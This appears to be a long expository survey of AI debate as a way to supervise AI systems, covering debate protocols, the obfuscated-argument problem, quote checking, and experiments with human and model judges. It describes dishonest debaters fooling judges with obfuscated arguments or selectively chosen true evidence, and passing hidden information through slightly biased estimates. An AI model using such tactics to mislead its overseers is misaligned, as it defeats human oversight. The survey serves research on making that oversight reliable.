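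In classical complexity theory, a judge can do as much with one debater as with two. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, and has only a tiny chance of convincing the judge of a false one. But the judge needs a full mathematical definition of the problem. If some steps of the computation are "ask a person whether this is acceptable", nobody can write that definition down, and Shamir's theorem no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) show that competition between two provers removes the need for such a definition. This is a good theoretical reason to have a second debater when the standard is human judgement.

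### Making honesty affordable

Bob beat Alice because he could do the arithmetic and find that the number after step 12 was 16. With 2¹⁰⁰ steps, he couldn't do that and would have to guess which half to dispute. The 2018 result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so this problem doesn't arise. Real debaters usually have about the same limited power, so if catching a lie takes far more computing than telling it, the liar wins and training rewards lying.

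Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for protocols that are *doubly efficient*. In such a protocol, the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs much less. The honest debater must also win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The midpoint protocol meets this standard as long as the debaters can run the computation themselves. For a computation of *T* steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, which is roughly the time needed to run the computation once. The judge reads about log *T* states (20 for a million steps) and asks people a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is.

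Cross-examination makes the protocol even simpler. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on. In the example, Alice would list 16 numbers and Bob would point to the first one that doesn't follow from the number before it.

The protocol also has to work when a step depends on a judgment people disagree about. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob thinks this estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of raters about the flaw. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

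How close Alice's estimate has to be depends on a number *K*, which measures how much small shifts in opinion can affect the final answer. If no single judgement shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K* points. The number of ratings grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, Alice's estimate has to be right to within about 1/600, and the judge collects about 20 million ratings to check it. The theorem then guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, so the debaters have to repeat the debate many times and use the majority result.

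The same method works when Alice has to find the solution herself. She first commits to a witness, such as a research plan, and the debate is about whether a thorough human review would approve it. The judge never has to carry out that review, but Alice must be able to write an argument, however long, that such a review could check from beginning to end.

The proof also assumes that the people who answer the judge's questions are right, apart from random disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

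### Obfuscated arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that Alice wouldn't need to write everything out, because the debaters would expand only the part of an argument they disagreed about. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain why they gave up on this hope after the physics debates at OpenAI. Their structured rules had dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but dishonest debaters could still construct arguments with a fatal mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

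In their method, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a smaller claim that would support it. The smaller claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and should have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it and then looks for another. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is less than 1 in 1,000. The debater has then almost certainly made at least one false claim that supports its answer, but neither it nor its opponent knows which claims are false.

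Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. In a slightly adapted version, Alice says that it is prime. She picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*, and none between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime must be in one of the two ranges. But if he could tell which range at every split, he could factor the number, and a widely used form of encryption depends on that being infeasible. Narrowing the range to a single candidate would take about 1,024 splits, so if he guesses each time, his chance of ending up at the factor is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

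Under the rule "find the flaw or lose", Alice wins this debate with a false claim. The judge could reverse the rule and reject any long argument that Alice can't show to be flawless, but then a dishonest Bob could defeat honest arguments by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere and that he doesn't know where. The judge can't tell from the transcript which rule to apply. Checking steps at random may not distinguish the honest argument from the dishonest one, because nearly every step of the dishonest one is also correct. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 10% chance of finding the mistake.

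Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 would be a problem in practice. An honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than a failure to find factors. In the physics debates, judges had no such clue. Honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any one claim could ruin them. Two of the honest arguments that the researchers began to write out had about 30 claims each and were still less than half complete. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about one of the smallest claims, which is probably too much to ask.

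Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a mistake in it. An argument can meet this condition by being short enough or by being robust, which means that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Experts can have good reasons to be confident in a claim but be unable to turn those reasons into such an argument. They may rely on concepts that a layperson doesn't have, or on an instinct that has worked in many similar cases.

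Barnes and Christiano also found that "win or lose" is the wrong incentive for debaters who state probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, an honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. 98% of the time, the claim turns out to be true and the dishonest figure looks better. They therefore replaced winning and losing with a score that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a debater does best on average by giving the true probability.

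### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use both ideas, robustness and probabilities, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They don't want to fall back on doubly-efficient debate, because Alice would have to write out everything. For instance, a debater who proposes a large change to a program would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

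In their protocol, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover*, who splits claims into smaller ones, and Bob is the *estimator*, who says how likely they are to be true. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
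4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination. If it would make the larger claim true, the result *m* is 1, and otherwise *m* is 0.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they return to step 2. At the lowest level, a human judgement supplies *m*.

Let *p* be Bob's estimate for the current claim. Let *s* be +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. In each round she gains

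$$w \times s \times (m - p)$$

and Bob loses the same amount. The weight *w* grows from round to round, so that a debater who catches a late inconsistency more than makes up for earlier losses. Alice therefore earns points by noticing that Bob's estimate for a claim doesn't fit his estimates for its parts, or doesn't fit the human judgement. She also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.

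Suppose Alice's main claim depends on ten subclaims that all have to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say, without contradicting himself, that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low and sends it straight to a human judge, then nine times out of ten she gains 0.1 points (leaving out the weight) and one time out of ten she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never identified the false subclaim.

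A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Alice would then gain only 0.1 points every time, even though Bob was completely wrong about the main claim. If he can spread his error equally thinly at the next level, she gains only 0.01, and 0.001 at the level after that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) deal with this by requiring Alice's arguments to be *stable*. A way of combining subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the combined answer has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, so a low ρ means a robust argument.

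| Alice's argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Ten true subclaims, all of them necessary | 10 |
| 66 of 99 research papers support the conclusion, and a majority is enough | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, and a majority is enough | 50 |
| Three true subclaims, any two of which are enough | 1.5 |

In the second row, Bob can overturn the majority only if at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers are wrong. To deny the conclusion, he has to assign those papers an average doubt of about 26%, and an honest Alice can gain that much by picking one of them.

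Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove two things about debates with *d* levels. First, if Alice has a stable way to split the question and can answer every subclaim correctly, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can limit her average score to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply, she therefore does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

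The second result doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is fragile or obfuscated, at worst she loses despite being right. This protocol therefore reverses "find the flaw or lose" by requiring Alice to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong.

With ten levels and three subclaims at each, honesty is guaranteed to earn at least 1/86 of a point if any two subclaims are enough, but only 1/177,147 if all three are necessary. Each extra subclaim also multiplies the computation Bob needs by eight, because he has to consider every combination. The proof constructs Bob by starting from arbitrary estimates and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. This requires already knowing the truth, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him.

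### Whether true claims have stable arguments

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the first version of the protocol on the Alignment Forum, in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes commented that she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. She argued that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol achieved this for her original examples. She also pointed out that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step has to be right.

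The authors largely agreed. They had already written in their post that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, thought most people who knew about the problem should still learn something from the result, if they hadn't realised that the problem threatened only completeness. This seems fair, but it matters most to a supervisor who can tolerate rejecting many correct answers. A developer who wants to use debate to train a model on hard questions can't tolerate this if honest answers to those questions usually lose.

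Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support it. Their co-authors later found that the paper's definition of stability broke its main theorem. The corrected 2026 version uses a different definition and no longer includes the result about independent evidence. Even if a similar result holds, the judge would have to know that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty dataset, for example, would not be independent evidence.

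Barnes sees two ways obfuscation might be manageable. It may be rare in practice, either because her recipe doesn't work for most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thinks the human debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone may design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. That would make long, fragile arguments usable on subjects the debaters understand well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

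Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wants future experiments to test whether judges get the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

Other commenters questioned the assumptions about Bob and the judge. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the debaters have the same knowledge and heuristics, and that it would fail if Alice were a stronger model. Another pointed out that if people consistently find negative-sounding claims improbable, Alice can exploit this, because she writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Irving called systematic bias "a big issue" and said that only some kinds might be fixable through the protocol.

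### Challenging stable arguments at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same stable problems but is simpler. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob then shows that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim, which Alice has to defend in the same way. At the lowest level, a person decides whether she is right.

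An honest Bob picks a subclaim at random. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so a random choice from the 66 has at least a 26% chance of hitting a false subclaim. For more complicated arguments, Bob solves an optimisation problem to find ρ and the probability with which to pick each subclaim, without needing to know whether any subclaim is true.

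Over *d* levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, which is 1 in 64 for three levels with ρ = 4. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her claim after one loss. In the three-level example, 293 debates expose a false claim at least 99% of the time, even though an argument with 99 papers or subclaims at every split has nearly a million claims at the bottom.

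These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not only on average over many. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning each one's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) recommend training him several times as often as her. A Bob who only has to pick subclaims at random should be easier to train.

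Bob can win this game without exposing anything false. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her conclusion, one mistake would overturn the majority, so she loses even if she has described every paper correctly. The researchers defend this rule by saying that we should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and fails if any of them is wrong. That is sensible for a review of published research, but less helpful for a calculation like the 16-step example, where every step matters. Each split there has ρ = 2, so if Bob picks halves at random over four rounds, he catches Alice in one of 16 debates on average. He could do as well by checking one random step.

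The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better on such problems if the only way to learn what people would decide is to ask them or to query a model that predicts their answers. If an argument's smallest claims are all different and its splits all have a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* answers to be right with probability 1 − ε. For three levels (*d* = 3) with ρ = 4 and a 1% error rate, that is 63 answers. This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks very few questions but Bob has to go through the whole argument. A better protocol would have to use something else, such as Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some knowledge of how human judgement works.

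### What a correct verdict leaves open

These theorems all concern who wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* looks at what else a debater can achieve while winning honestly. If several transcripts would win, Alice can choose among them for reasons of her own. In the caffeine review, for example, she might have to discuss a dozen flawed studies, and could describe them in an order and a tone that turn the judge against one drinks company, even though the verdict on caffeine would still be correct.

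In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice estimates what people would say, the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can therefore make her estimates slightly too high or too low, and use the direction to signal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. Small biases hardly affect her chance of winning. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It also grows with the square of the bias, so doubling the bias reveals about four times as much.

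The researchers partly address this by letting the cross-examiner look for errors that lean the same way over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and restricts only this way of passing information, so Alice can still choose which true things to mention. A stricter winning condition can limit what she conveys only as far as it leaves her fewer ways to win.

### Learning what the judge accepts

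The proofs also assume that the debaters know how the verifier will rule on any debate, but in training they have to learn this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models this learning as a long series of questions. The debaters start with a set of possible verifiers, one of which is real. After each debate they see the verdict but never the correct answer, and the researchers count how often the proposer answers incorrectly.

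A proposer that loses a debate can't easily tell whether its answer was wrong or it defended a right answer badly. An opponent that only wants to win has no reason to help it find out. The researchers show that in some cases competing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating opponent raises objections in good faith, so that the verdict reveals as much as possible about the verifier. But the model assumes that cooperating debaters want to find the correct answer, which supervisors can't assume about the AI systems they are trying to check.

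Judging errors do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. Suppose debaters need at most 10 mistakes to learn from a perfect judge. If the judge gets 100 debates wrong, they may give about 1,000 wrong answers, up to a constant factor. In the standard theory of learning from labelled examples, where the learner sees an answer after each question, 100 wrong labels would lead to not many more than 100 mistakes. The debaters' error rate may never fall to the judge's, however long they train.

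## Crediting only evidence that has been checked

The verifier in a mathematical protocol applies a fixed rule, but the judge in an experiment has to read a transcript and decide what to believe. In one popular design, the debaters argue about a story that the judge can't see, and a simple program checks their quotes against it. This makes the decision easier because the judge has some evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either debater.

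### What a matching quote establishes

In the version that Khan and colleagues used, debaters put markers around each quote. A program converts the quote and the story to lower case, removes punctuation, and searches the story for the quote. It labels an exact match as verified and anything else as unverified. Khan and colleagues instructed the judge not to trust unverified quotes, or quotes in ordinary quotation marks without the markers.

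A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the story in that order. Suppose the question is whether Mara, a ship's engineer, sabotaged the engine, and the story contains the sentence "The captain never believed that Mara had sabotaged the engine". A debater can quote "Mara had sabotaged the engine", and the program will verify it. Because the program ignores punctuation, it will also verify "No survivors were found" when the story contains "No, survivors were found". A match doesn't show who is speaking, whether the speaker is lying, or whether the passage is relevant to the question. It also doesn't show whether the debater has left out a passage that supports the opposite answer.

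The program also rejects some good evidence. If a debater gets one word wrong, or skips a few words in the middle, the whole quote fails.

The opponent has read the story too, and can quote the rest of the captain's sentence. So the program guards against invented passages and leaves misleading ones to the opponent. Khan and colleagues told their debaters that they would earn points for exposing a misleading quote and lose points for unverified quotes and repetition. But the judge's instructions don't include these points. They only tell the judge to decide which answer is more likely to be correct and to be wary of unverified quotes. The quote rule therefore limits what evidence the judge should rely on, but a debater still wins by convincing the judge that its answer is more likely to be correct.

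Even this limit works only if the judge pays attention to the labels. Khan and colleagues tested this by altering debate transcripts for 150 questions, either removing the markers from one debater's quotes or relabelling its verified quotes as unverified. Under their early instructions, the model judge was about equally accurate however the quotes were labelled. After they rewrote the instructions to stress verification, accuracy was high when the debater with the wrong answer had the unverified quotes, and low when the debater with the right answer had them, because the judge discarded genuine evidence that was falsely labelled. A judge who follows the rule strictly therefore depends on the program labelling quotes correctly.

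### Human debaters and a hidden story

The first experiments to show a clear benefit from debate in this setting used human debaters and judges. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. The participants took turns debating and judging. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters and came from QuALITY, a difficult reading-comprehension dataset. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one.

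In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotes. The judge saw verified quotes highlighted in yellow, and a side panel listed them in the order they appeared in the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and decided whether to continue.

The scoring rewarded accurate probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue, the judge scored

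$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who was 80% confident in an answer would have to expect another round to raise that to about 83% for the round to be worthwhile. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so quotes improved the score only if they persuaded the judge.

For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies with human consultants, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Each consultant had twice as much space as a debater, so the judge could see as many words and quotes per round as in a debate.

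| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Newly quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Judges in consultancy saw more of the story than judges in debate and did worse. The extra quotes may not have harmed them, since a judge who is struggling will ask for more. The comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers introduced consultancy months after the first debates and the mix of participants changed. Still, consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so a large supply of genuine quotes isn't enough to keep a judge from being misled.

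Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote so much because the judge has no other reason to trust them. In debate, even a claim without a quote becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it. If this is right, the judges credited what the program had verified and also gave some credit to claims that had survived a challenge.

The researchers discuss a stricter fallback rule, under which a judge decides for a debater only if that debater has given "positive proof" of its answer. They accept that this would give up some of the power of the original proposal, which was meant to treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as reliable proof. They expect judges to be able to rely more on unrefuted claims as debaters improve.

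They also chose not to make judges punish every exposed lie, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges can't always tell whether a debater has lied. The judges mostly ruled against anyone caught in an obvious lie anyway. In at least one debate, the debater with the correct answer lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

Debate and consultancy each produced about 25 wrong verdicts. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a crucial passage. Debate largely solved that problem, but in 46% of its wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence when it was needed. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

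The same study also used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the debater and the consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so the opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 debaters supplied only 127 characters of new quotes per round, about a third as much as human debaters, and 35% of the text they quoted had already been quoted. An opponent with access to the whole story doesn't help the judge much unless it finds the right passages.

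### Model debaters that quote better

Khan and colleagues got better results from models a few months later. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another copy, which couldn't see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. These experiments ran in December 2023 and January 2024. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4-Turbo, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

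| What the judge saw | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human results come from 21 judges. A model judge that could read the whole story was correct about 92% of the time, so debate closed much of the gap.

Verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This may be partly because persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotes from the story, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotes or repeat themselves. Because the judge distrusted unverified quotes, selecting for persuasiveness partly meant selecting for real evidence.

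Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey during the study, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes. In 67% of wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes badly. In 26%, quotes could not easily have demonstrated the answer, and in 14% the answer depended on large inferences beyond what the story said. In consultancy, the most common problem was a dishonest consultant withholding the decisive passage. When a consultant presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

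### The evidence rule or the hidden text

A verified quote gives the judge part of a story they couldn't otherwise see and assurance that it is genuine. The increase from 48% to 76% for model judges could come from either of these or from the debaters' reasoning.

Consultants used the same quote checker as debaters, so the checker alone can't explain why debate did better than consultancy. For model judges, a single advocate's arguments and verified quotes raised accuracy only 6 points above guessing, and hearing from the other side as well added another 22. But the second advocate contributes both quotes and objections, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's double-consultancy experiment, judges did about as well with two separate cases as with a debate, which suggests that the second set of evidence may matter more than the objections.

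In an appendix, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies in which the advocates could use only arguments, only quotes, or both. Compared with allowing both, accuracy was lower with arguments alone, because an advocate for the wrong answer could lie more easily, and much higher with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because human judges find them more natural and real uses of language models will include them.

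This is the best support in these studies for crediting only checked evidence, but it doesn't show how much the check itself contributes. Taking away the quotes removes both the passages and the assurance that they are genuine, so the loss of accuracy could come from losing either. The relabelling test comes closer to isolating the check, because the judge saw the same words with different labels. The labels made little difference under the early instructions.

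Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were genuine, so a judge who believed all of them would seldom have been wrong. Checking quotes matters most when a debater would otherwise invent evidence. Khan and colleagues expect that without the check, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is true, and the judge would have no way of noticing. None of the comparisons above measures this effect. To do so, researchers would have to train one group of debaters with the check and another without it, and let both quote equally often.

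I think that most of the accuracy in these results came from showing the judge well-chosen parts of the hidden story, and that the check mainly ensured those parts were genuine.

Two earlier experiments on the same question set, which Michael and colleagues discuss, also fit this. The judge could skim the story for 90 seconds, and one or two rounds of debate didn't help. Those debates were also shorter and the judge couldn't ask questions, so access to the story may not be the only reason debate didn't help. Khan and colleagues also found no general benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

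Many real questions have no single trusted text to search. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use simulators, experimental data or published research. In mathematics, the equivalent of an unverified quote might be a theorem that a debater cites without proving. They also point out that a model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any source, and a strict rule would give it no credit for that knowledge.

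### True facts that mislead

Even when every fact is checked perfectly, the debaters can choose which true facts to reveal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this problem with a model called *feature debate*. The world is a long list of features, each with a numerical value, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters know all the values, but the judge knows only how likely different worlds are. The debaters take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge then works out the expected answer from the revealed features, and each debater does better the closer its own answer is to the judge's.

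The debaters never lie in this model. Kovařík and Carey argue that a lie would be pointless, because the opponent could point it out, and the judge could then check that feature and punish the liar.

If each debater can reveal *N* features and the answer depends on at most *N*, the debate always reaches the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. This guarantee fails if the answer depends on even one more feature. Suppose a claim is true only if 11 features all equal exactly 1, and each debater can reveal 10. The honest debater reveals 10 features that equal 1, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant ones. If the judge thinks an unseen feature could be any number from 0 to 1, it assigns zero probability to the last one being exactly 1, so it rejects a true claim with complete confidence.

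An average case can also go badly. Suppose each of the 11 features is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Until the judge has seen all 11, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A debater who answers "50%" can therefore keep the judge at 50% by revealing nothing relevant, whatever the other debater does.

These questions are deliberately awkward, but selective evidence can also mislead on ordinary ones. Kovařík and Carey consider facts that are independent pieces of evidence, which means that once we know the answer, learning one fact tells us nothing about the others. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount. Taking logarithms turns this into addition:

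$$\text{final log-odds} = \text{starting log-odds} + \sum_i \log_2 \frac{P(\text{fact}_i \mid \text{innocent})}{P(\text{fact}_i \mid \text{guilty})}$$

In this example, Mara is innocent, and the judge starts at 50%, or log-odds of 0. Three passages in the story look bad for her. Each is four times as likely if she is guilty, so it contributes −2. Twelve other passages look mildly good for her. Each is twice as likely if she is innocent, so it contributes +1. A judge who read everything would reach log-odds of 12 − 6 = 6, which is odds of 64 to 1, or a 98% chance, that she is innocent.

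Each debater does best by showing its strongest passages first, then irrelevant ones once those run out. The table shows what the judge then concludes.

| Passages each debater shows | Evidence for innocence | Evidence for guilt | Judge's probability that Mara is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 11% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 89% |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 98% |

With three passages each, every quote is genuine, relevant and in context, and neither debater has made a mistake, but the judge is still 89% sure of the wrong answer. The judge would be closer to the truth with only one passage each, so a slightly longer debate can make the verdict less accurate. Having an opponent helps a little. If a consultant arguing for Mara's guilt had shown the same three passages alone, the judge would have put her chance of innocence below 2%, rather than at 11%.

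The judge in this model treats the passages as if nobody had selected them, but a more careful judge could allow for the selection. If both debaters start with their strongest evidence, each passage the honest debater has yet to show is worth at most 1, the value of its weakest passage so far. Suppose the judge also knows that the story contains 15 relevant passages. The debaters have shown six, so the other nine could add as many as 9 points in Mara's favour and move the total from −3 to +6. The judge should therefore not convict her yet. But a judge who can't read the story will seldom know how many relevant passages it contains.

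Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes their scores a lot. This test is useful, but a debate can pass it and still produce a wrong verdict. In Mara's case, each debater shows the same passages whoever goes first, and the judge reaches the same wrong answer.

A dishonest debater can also use facts to waste the honest debater's time. Suppose it quotes Mara's signed confession. The honest debater may need three quotes to show that someone else forged it. If the debate allows only a few quotes, the honest debater will have few left for the rest of its case, even though the judge no longer believes the confession.

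This problem was probably less severe in the experiments with stories. Human debaters needed to quote only 3.5% of a story on average, which suggests that a few passages were usually enough to settle the question. Michael and colleagues warn that expert intuition may be different, because it can rest on many examples that aren't convincing individually, like the twelve passages in Mara's favour.

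### Letting debaters summarise

Mara's defender could solve the problem by saying that twelve passages point to her innocence and quoting three of them. The opponent could then dispute the number, and they could debate that instead. Kovařík and Carey expect such broad claims to be critical to debate's success. In their example, the judge can look at only one pixel of a photograph. One debater says the photograph shows a dog and a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other says the patch is the collar of a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts itself or makes a claim about a single pixel, which the judge can check.

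A judge who credits only verified quotes can't use this solution. No quote from the story shows that twelve passages favour Mara, so the judge would have to ignore the statement, even if the opponent could have disputed it. Strict evidence rules protect the judge from invented facts but make it harder to correct a biased selection of true ones. Accepting undisputed summaries makes that correction easier, but again exposes the judge to false claims that the opponent fails to notice.

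Michael and colleagues find a similar trade-off in courts. In countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, a lawyer for each side tries to win by any means the rules allow, on the theory that this will bring out the best evidence for both. Critics object that the outcome depends on the lawyers' skill and resources, that lawyers can surprise each other with evidence they kept secret, and that hostile presentation distorts the facts. Some other legal systems have a neutral magistrate investigate instead.

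AI debate can avoid some of these problems. Both debaters can be copies of one model with access to the same text, which removes most differences in skill and resources, and long debates are cheaper than long trials. A neutral AI magistrate would be harder to arrange because it would have to be an AI that already seeks the truth, which is what debate is meant to produce. But even equally skilled advocates with the same documents can present a distorted selection of them, as Mara's case shows.

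### Claims that judges already have opinions about

Judges seldom have strong views beforehand on questions about obscure science-fiction stories, but they do on COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Experts had already labelled each claim true or false by checking it against scientific papers.

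The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave them relevant sources to cite in support of their arguments. A citation is weaker evidence than a matching quote, because naming a source doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

The judges were 68 people, selected from 650 candidates. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. Each judge gave an opinion on a claim, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then gave a final verdict. Judges could ask questions during the rounds. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

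| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges than for sceptical ones. But debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptical judges could also be due to chance.

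Consultancy did the most damage when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges in this position kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges. Mainstream judges abandoned about 13% of their correct initial answers in debate, compared with 36% across all their consultancies. A well-sourced case for a false claim can evidently persuade people who started with the right answer, and hearing the other side protects many of them.

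In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges. After a debate, AI judges that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of human judges were right 78.5% of the time, while those without an assigned personality were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

The COVID-19 study avoids one weakness of the experiments with stories, because its judges could draw on what they already knew. But the AI systems had sources to cite in both debate and consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy measures the value of a second advocate. It doesn't show whether judges would do better if they refused to credit claims without a citation.

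## How well human and model judges decide

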